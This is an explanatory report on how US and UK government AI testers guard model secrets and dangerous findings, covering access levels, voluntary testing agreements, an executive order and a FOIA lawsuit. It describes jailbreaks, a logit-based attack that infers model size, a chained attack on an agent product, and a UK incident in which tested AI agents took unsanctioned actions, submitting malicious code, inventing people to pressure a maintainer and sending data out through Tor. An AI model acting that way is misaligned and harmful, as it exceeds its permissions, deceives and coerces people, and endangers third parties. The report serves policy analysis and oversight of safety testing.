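# How government AI testers protect trade secrets and dangerous findings

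## What a government AI tester holds and how it can get out

Several governments now test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, often before their developers release them. The testers check whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether the safeguards against such uses work. In the United States, a small center in the Commerce Department does this testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. The term "government assessor" covers both, any other public body that does such testing, and their contractors.

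A government AI tester holds trade secrets and hazardous findings that other people would like to have. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. Agencies also use a broader term, confidential business information, for commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to an agency. Hazardous findings are test results or methods that could help someone cause serious harm if they became known.

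### What the assessor may hold

The most valuable item is the model's weights, the numbers a trained model consists of. Whoever copies them can run the model. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), an inventory of what each side in a test has reason to keep private, puts the cost of training a leading commercial model in the tens of millions of dollars. Testers seldom get the weights. Usually the model stays on the developer's servers and testers send it prompts from outside. But a government body can host a proprietary model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) put OpenAI's o3 on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. The laboratory wanted o3 for national security research, not for testing, so the case shows only that a developer will, on some terms, let its model run on a government machine.

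A tester may also hold details of the model's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers) and training recipe. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are one year behind would need almost three times the computing power to get the same result, which explains why developers stopped publishing these details in their technical reports.

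Government testers also hold information about a model's safeguards. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan prompts and answers for forbidden content. Testers want to know how these safeguards work so they can test them. They also want a version of the model with the safeguards off, called a "helpful-only" model, to measure the worst the model could do. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently hand over such versions. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

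The assessor also has its own secrets, chiefly its test questions. A model that has trained on the questions will score well whatever its real ability, and questions in fields such as cyberattack may be dangerous to publish. A developer that hosts the model can record every prompt, so the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and not on their fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues draw a parallel with Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognized the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test.

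They define the conflict with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. If P_M and R_E overlap, there is a privacy problem. If P_E and R_M also overlap, the problem is mutual. In practice P_E and R_M often overlap, because the owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the evaluator work.

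Last come the results: scores, transcripts, and working methods for getting past a safeguard.

### Why the owner's consent is not enough

A leaked trade secret hurts its owner, who can weigh that loss against the benefits of openness and may agree to disclosure; some developers publish their weights as a commercial strategy. A leaked hazardous finding hurts third parties who had no part in the test and were not consulted, such as people whose computers an attacker enters or whom a pathogen infects. So neither the developer's consent nor its objection settles whether an assessor may publish such a finding. An objection may also be self-serving, since a company has an obvious motive to call a merely embarrassing result hazardous.

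A single document can be both a trade secret and a dangerous finding. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the two governments' testers, including details of its safeguard architecture and the vulnerabilities it had already documented. A competitor could learn from such a file how Anthropic builds its filters and which designs had failed, and someone who wanted forbidden help from the model could learn how to get round those filters. Even if Anthropic waived its claim to secrecy, the risk of helping attackers would still be a reason to withhold the file.

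Some findings become less risky to disclose once the developer fixes the underlying flaw, but no comparable fix exists for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and built an attack from them that worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed both flaws within one business day and could then describe them in public at little risk.

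### Four ways out

Material can leave an assessor by lawful disclosure, by break-in, through insiders, or by onward sharing.

Lawful disclosure happens when a statute, a court or a legislature requires the agency to release a record. The main US law for this is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agency records unless an exemption applies. A nonprofit sued under FOIA for documents on the US testing framework, and the administration then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This is the only one of the four routes that exists for the public's benefit, so the public loses out if it is closed.

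Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorized access leaks, sells or misuses what they can see. It can combine with a break-in by outsiders, as it did at Anthropic in April 2026. The company had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws, to a few dozen organizations, but a small group from a private online forum gained access on the day it was announced. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly used that person's credentials, along with details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training work, to guess where the model was. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the account to Bloomberg, whose source supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group was able to use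 the model, but nothing in the account suggests that it copied the weights. The contractor worked for Anthropic, not for a government, though CAISI and the National Security Agency reportedly also had access to Mythos at the time.

David Lindner, a corporate security chief interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access. The risk also grows for any assessor that gives access to more staff, contractors and partner agencies. As a hypothetical example, if each person independently had a one in a thousand chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 people and about 63% with 1,000.

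Information can also leave a government tester through deliberate sharing with other parts of government. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, that an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, regularly gives feedback, and that CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. PBS News reports that in the fall of 2026, CAISI officials were also asked to report informally to a White House office. Each transfer may be lawful and sensible, and isn't a leak in the ordinary sense, but it gives the developer's secrets to a second body, perhaps under different rules.

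A tester who works with several developers may unintentionally benefit competitors by carrying know-how from one to the next. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) raises this risk for evaluators in general. It applies quite strongly to CAISI, which has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

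The list of four assumes that people cause leaks, but models under test can also act without permission. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network in July 2026, with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on July 25. On July 28 the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute found no real-world harm. The agents had not broken out of their sandbox (the sealed-off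 part of the system they ran in), since the testers had given them the internet connection. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring, and was able to resume most of its work by October 1.

### What each level of access finds and exposes

How much sensitive information a tester could leak depends on its level of access to the model. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, and lets the tester fine-tune the model (train it further on the tester's own data). White-box access gives the tester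 full access to the system, including its activations (the intermediate values it computes) and gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the output). "Deep access" is a looser term for anything beyond prompts and answers, including safeguard designs and versions of the model with safeguards removed.

The paper defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, based on these depths and the amount of accompanying documentation. All three give the tester at least 20 business days, a figure from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By comparison, UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

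AL1 combines black-box access with basic information about the model. It is enough to find obvious vulnerabilities and any dangerous ability that appears under ordinary prompting. It is poor at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behavior triggered by a particular input), because no tester can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. AL1 exposes little of the model's design, but it includes the helpful-only version, an outline of how the filters work and the power to switch classifiers off, as UK AISI did with the cyber classifiers in July. The access levels are therefore a much better guide to the exposure of trade secrets than to danger.

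AL2 adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the responses of the safety classifiers, and log-probabilities, which are useful to both honest testers and thieves. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to calculate each token's probability of coming next. If a model gives the right letter to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, a tester who can see the probabilities can read the 30% off a single run, while a black-box tester who asks 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

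A thief could use a model's token scores to estimate its size. The model computes these scores by multiplying its last internal state, a list of *h* numbers, by a fixed table with one row for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary. *V* might be 100,000 and *h* only a few thousand. However many prompts the thief sends, the resulting lists of *V* scores can vary in only *h* independent directions. By collecting more than *h* lists and counting those directions, the thief can find *h*, the width of the model, from which a specialist can estimate its overall size. (Log-probabilities differ from raw scores by a constant within each list, which adds at most one to the count.) Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2024, and Charnock and colleagues use it as their example of what grey-box access can reveal. The tester's own products are also sensitive at this level.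 A dataset that strips out a model's refusals, or a list of weak spots in a classifier, would help whoever stole it.

AL3 gives testers white-box access and comprehensive documentation, including a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, and the prompts the company uses to attack its own safeguards. Testers can look for abilities that prompting misses and for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Access to activations and gradients also makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, in the worst case its weights. Keeping the model on the developer's servers lowers that risk. Testing inside a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it, might lower it further. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits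 comes from models with public weights.

### The dilemma

Testers with shallow access miss dangers, but deeper access gives them more sensitive material that could leak. OpenAI's account of its own program offers some evidence that deeper access helps. The company gave UK AISI unreleased safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models and the reasoning of its safety monitors, and received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says some of these failures would have been much harder for malicious users to find. It seems risky to discount flaws that only a privileged tester can find, because attackers have months to search while testers have days or weeks, and safeguard designs can themselves leak.

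Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is feasible today and call leaks by third parties unlikely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for private auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and penetration testers (hired hackers) under controlled terms. Both papers date from January 2026, before the Mythos intrusion and the UK incident. The comparison with auditors also fits a government less closely, because a government answers to information laws and other agencies in ways an accounting firm does not.

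Developers can refuse testing because it rests on voluntary agreements in both countries. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release testing in September 2026, weeks after the institute's incident report. The article leaves the reason open. The institute lost the chance for its findings to change the model's safeguards before launch.

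If an assessor responds to such worries by keeping everything to itself, nobody outside can check its work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. UK AISI, by contrast, admitted in its incident report that it had misconfigured the task in a number of the July runs, so the agents wrongly believed the rules allowed no solution. Because the institute published this mistake, outsiders can take it into account when they judge what Mythos 5 did.

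## Voluntary testing agreements in the United States and the United Kingdom

No law in either country requires a developer to give CAISI or UK AISI an unreleased model. Both institutes get access through agreements that developers chose to sign, and most of the wording of those agreements is not public. The safety of a developer's secrets therefore depends largely on what the agreements contain and on whether the government keeps to them.

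### The American agreements

The first two agreements date from August 29, 2024. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after launch. The institute planned to send both companies feedback on safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The two institutes had already agreed to test models jointly and share model access, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Access that a company gave to one government could therefore reach the other, so the company would want to know whether it could refuse.

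At first, the two institutes published results from their confidential tests. They tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarized the findings in each field, with a longer technical report for specialists.

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He wanted the center to evaluate and enhance American AI while keeping it secure. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

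According to NIST's brief description of the terms, CAISI may test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, with evaluators from other agencies and often with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST also said the agreements were flexible enough to keep up with fast changes in AI. This flexibility is convenient for a tester, but a developer may prefer a fixed list of what the tester can do with its model.

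### What the testers were given in 2025

The fullest public accounts of work under these agreements come from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one on September 12, 2025.

Anthropic gave both governments several early versions of its filters, called "constitutional classifiers". The testers could try an attack on an unprotected model first and then on versions with more and more protection. They could also see the scores the classifiers gave each attempt, so they could tell whether they were getting closer. They found several kinds of weakness, including a universal jailbreak, which is a method that works across many forbidden requests. That finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only the one flaw.

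OpenAI began similar work with UK AISI in May 2025 and met its testers about once a week through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that testers could keep attacking. After each round of attacks, it strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again. By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. A successful universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing it set off many warnings that would probably get an ordinary user banned.

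When CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, it found two flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After further analysis, it combined them with a second kind of attack and got control of a user's session. A tester therefore has some reason to withhold even a flaw that seems harmless until the developer has fixed it.

Both companies had an interest in looking cooperative, but the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the main facts, including that the institute received non-public tools and details of safeguards. Neither company mentions a leak from this work. That is mildly reassuring, though a company may not know about a leak or may prefer not to disclose it.

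### How UK AISI guards what it holds

Britain's AI Security Institute has written more about its own security than CAISI has. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that the institute holds both commercially sensitive information and information on how to misuse AI or remove its safeguards. It adds that an evaluator's work might produce a system more dangerous than the one the developer handed over.

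The institute protects against insiders mainly by limiting who sees what. It divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members, and gives each group access only to what its role requires. It uses a code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release test, so that someone outside the team would learn less from a stray message. It also hires or assigns specialists to try to break into its development systems. It follows the government's rules for commercially sensitive information and adds some extra measures.

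These are sensible precautions. The lists reduce the number of people who could leak a given secret. Code names are weaker because they don't stop a dishonest team member from leaking it. The institute gives no results from its break-in tests, so outsiders can't check how good the defenses are. The measures it described were also aimed at people, but the trouble in July 2026 came from AI agents.

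UK AISI also asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its prompts, because logs would expose its test questions. While the model runs on a company's servers, the institute has to trust the company to keep that promise. A 2024 trial explored using a secure enclave as a technical alternative.

The institute was still working out how much to tell developers about its findings, including how to tell a company when tests of its model had turned up something that might bear on national security. A developer could therefore submit a model for testing and not learn of the most serious problem the testers found.

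### What the British public gets to see

In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out a cautious publication policy. It would keep the details of its methods confidential, because a developer that knew them could manipulate the results. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its findings and to withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* repeats that the institute can't release everything, because its results often contain sensitive material.

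The UK's AI Security Institute gives the public a report on general trends and gives other readers more information. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, findings from the institute's evaluations inform its regular dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts.

The UK government won't always confirm that a test took place. In January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked in Parliament whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. He declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government therefore treated even the fact of access as sensitive. There is a case for this before a launch,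 when a competitor could learn that a new model is nearly ready, but the case is much weaker afterward. Developers that cooperate often announce it themselves, so the policy mostly conceals which companies did not cooperate.

The institute's account of its security measures does not cover information requests. Because the institute is part of a government department, it falls under the UK's freedom of information law, which has exemptions for commercial interests and national security. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that the consultancy Valliance learned through a request that the technology department had run no trials in the seven months after it signed a memorandum with OpenAI. The response is weak evidence of how the government would treat a request for a model's test results, because the memorandum was separate from the institute's testing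 arrangements and disclosing that no trials had taken place carried little risk of revealing a secret.

### Which terms are public

The public knows the names of five companies with American agreements and the broad permissions that NIST listed, but not the terms that would matter most after a leak. NIST's announcements leave out how long CAISI may keep a model or its documents, which agencies may receive copies, and whether officials may use test results to take action against the developer. They also leave out how quickly CAISI must report a breach to the company, who pays for the damage, and whether a developer can block a report.

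The administration did not disclose the details of the May 2026 agreements when it announced them, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news summary from that month. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 agreements provided no public transparency on testing and did not include all the leading developers.

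Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the Commerce Department had removed the short announcement from its website by May 11. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's general site. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Some secrecy about the agreements is reasonable, because a clause that said where a model is stored and who guards it would help a thief. But a thief would probably not benefit from knowing that CAISI must report a breach within, say, 24 hours, or delete a model after 60 days. Publishing clauses like these would let outsiders judge the protections without exposing what they protect.

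### The protections in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

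Section 3(b)(ii) makes that access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use ...". These requirements match a developer's likely concerns fairly well. Cybersecurity requirements address break-ins, and insider-risk requirements address staff who leak or steal. Limits on use could stop an agency that received a model for testing from using it in its own operations. Nondisclosure requirements could restrict sharing with other offices. But an executive order cannot override a statute, so FOIA still applies to any records the agencies hold.

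The word "appropriate" leaves the actual rules to the officials who design the framework. The administration has withheld the framework's text, which is now the subject of a lawsuit, so the public cannot yet see what rules, if any, stand behind the list. The order also ties the protections to model access and does not mention safeguard documents or test results. Officials may well have covered these in the framework, but the order does not clearly require it.

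A developer also can't enforce the order in court. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States, its agencies or its employees. Presidents routinely include this clause in executive orders. If an agency breached the framework by letting a contractor copy a model's weights, the developer could not sue for the violation of section 3(b)(ii) alone. It would need another basis, such as a binding contract or a statute. A later president could also revoke the order. President Biden's main order on AI lasted from October 30, 2023 to January 20, 2025.

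The order also spreads sensitive material across the government. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on the framework, while the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. The order allows access by "the Federal Government" without naming the agency that will hold the model. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. It also said participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' architecture, their training data and the results of their own attack tests.

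### The halt to CAISI's public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the halt may have been partly due to a dispute over which group should do it.

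The stated reason was security. Officials worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The concern is serious, because a report that explains how testers got past a safeguard could help someone repeat the attack. Even a table of scores can show a foreign intelligence service which company's weights are most worth stealing. These dangers are reasons to delay or edit particular reports. Halting all of them would also require an argument that officials can't reliably tell a safe report from a dangerous one, and the accounts of the instruction don't include one.

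Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on June 26. In a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he agreed that foreign adversaries might steal AI technology and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that public findings help other researchers and the companies that build and test models. He also noted that CAISI had warned American businesses against unsafe products by publishing its work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible".

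The halt was partial. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Representative Ro Khanna cited this assessment in an August 13 letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). He complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly no longer included findings on how far the models spread propaganda and censor their answers. The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study this and publish the results as appropriate. Khanna asked Lutnick to give specific reasons by September 1 for the blocked reports, the deleted agreement page and the changes of leadership.

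If Khanna's information was right, danger alone doesn't easily explain what the government chose to publish. It published a finding that a freely downloadable model would attempt cyberattacks, but withheld findings about political bias, which would be of little use to an attacker. Publishing the cyberattack finding makes sense because the model was already out and people who ran it needed the warning. I can't think of a comparable security reason for withholding the bias findings, and Khanna's letter, which relies on press reports, doesn't identify one.

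Outside experts have worried more about the center's independence. The Associated Press reported that some critics fear the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public interest. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

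The halt also makes it difficult to judge whether CAISI is effective. Transformer reviewed the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. The documents listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI, which has less money than UK AISI and under a third of its staff, may have found nothing, or it may have found a great deal and reported it privately. Without CAISI's reports, outsiders and most members of Congress can't tell which.

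### When the tester changes hands

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and in November the center, by then called CAISSI, still had no permanent director.

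The center's reporting line also changed. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. In October, Trump also made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar.

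Britain also moved its institute, which had belonged to the technology department since its founding, closer to the center of government. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

After a developer signs a testing agreement with a government body, that body's officials can end up working for different people. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with a small research body inside a standards institute. Two years later, officials from that body were due to work for people who shape national cyber policy. Commercial contracts often cover a similar risk with a change-of-control clause, which lets a company leave or renegotiate if someone buys its partner.

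A legally binding, plain promise to keep a secret should survive such a change, because a contract with a government agency normally binds the government and not just the official who signed it. But a memorandum of understanding may not be binding, and outsiders cannot tell without seeing the text. Promises about who may see the material and what they may use it for are more fragile. A new supervisor might count as an authorized reader without anyone breaking the agreement, and a term such as "national security purposes" could cover uses the developer did not anticipate.

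Anthropic has the most obvious reason to care whether testing is kept separate from enforcement. The administration labeled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo. Later, the government used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, formally made that decision, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, so this is not a case of a company's test results being used against it. But the tester and the enforcer were in the same department, and none of the published terms requires them to be kept separate.

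Some people argue that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money by placing it closer to the president, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and good security is expensive. OpenAI still wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced models through a stronger CAISI, according to its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

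A developer that loses confidence can stop cooperating. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test its new models. Withholding a new model doesn't protect what the institute already has, which includes any documents it was allowed to keep and its staff's knowledge of how earlier safeguards worked.

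Congress could make the American center more stable by writing its role into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would do that and raise the center's funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to a different department, such as Energy, War or State. If the center moved, developers' secrets would again be held by an agency they had not made their agreements with.

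## Freedom-of-information law and the withheld US rules for AI testing

The lawsuit over the withheld testing framework depends on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). How judges interpret the law also matters to developers, because it would govern requests for their own documents.

Under FOIA, a requester doesn't have to give a reason, and the agency normally has 20 business days to respond. It can withhold material that fits one of nine exemptions, but it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. If the requester sues, the agency has to justify each withholding to a judge. Responses often take far longer than the law allows. The backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

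### The request and the lawsuit

The White House finished the framework around August 1, 2026, and discussed it with selected AI companies on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and the attending companies agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported. Much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered. According to Forlini (2026), the White House planned to share the details only with a select group of companies that might take part.

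Some of the framework's contents leaked, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects the press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either condition, and excludes open-source models. During the 30-day government review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs access, and the company's own employees would face limits on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, and if the reports are right, the log would help catch a dishonest insider among them.

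On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit concerned with threats to American democracy, sent the same request for the documents to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls from within the Commerce Department. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) covers the framework's text, its legal authority and the companies involved. It also covers the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order set up. Protect Democracy sent no request to NIST, so CAISI's agreements with developers are not at issue in the case.

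The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". In March, when it proposed its first FOIA rules, the office had affirmed a commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure of records" (*Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act*, 2026). The science office told Protect Democracy to deliver its request another way. The other two agencies did not acknowledge the requests they received within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to speed up a request.

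On September 1, Protect Democracy sued all four in federal court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction that would make them produce the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30. The nonprofit conceded that judges seldom grant such orders in FOIA cases, but it cited several cases in which they had done so when a delay would have made the records useless. One involved census records while the census was still under way. Protect Democracy argued that Congress would soon vote on renewing a cybersecurity law that GOLD EAGLE depends on, and that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so each one would pass through the review before outsiders could examine the rules.

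In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right also sent the White House a letter urging it to release the text (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

In a joint status report on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that the government had given to AI companies, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and records showing the legal authority for both programs. It no longer asked for the full lists of participating companies. The Information describes the narrower request as an agreement with the government, which makes the government's answer six weeks later more surprising.

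### The October 30 letter

On October 30, ONCD wrote on behalf of all four agencies that they had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would not release any of them, even in part. Protect Democracy posted the letter on its website with the accompanying Vaughn index (named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, 1973), which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes both documents.

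The first record, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is a seven-page Word file dated July 31, 2026. The agencies withheld it under Exemptions 1 (classified information), 3 (information that another statute protects) and 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice).

The second is a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, nine days before President Trump signed the final version. The agencies cited only Exemption 5. They offered this draft as the record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

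The other 28 records, totaling 46 pages, are messages to AI developers that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. All are emails except one letter from the Commerce Department, and they date from June 25 to September 17. The agencies claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, the last of which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. They said the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD for national security purposes.

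Protect Democracy had asked for the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, but the index contains no record described that way. By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

### Exemption 1: classified information

Exemption 1 applies only to information that officials have properly classified. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, explained in a surveillance case that officials must follow the procedures in Executive Order 13,526, which governs classification, and that the information must meet the order's standards for what may be secret.

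ONCD said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The classification order uses "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret material, "serious damage" for secret material and "damage" for the lowest level, so ONCD's wording is closest to the top secret standard. That wording is hard to reconcile with what an unnamed White House official told Axios on August 3, three days after the date on the framework. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to decide which models are covered, but not for a classified framework.

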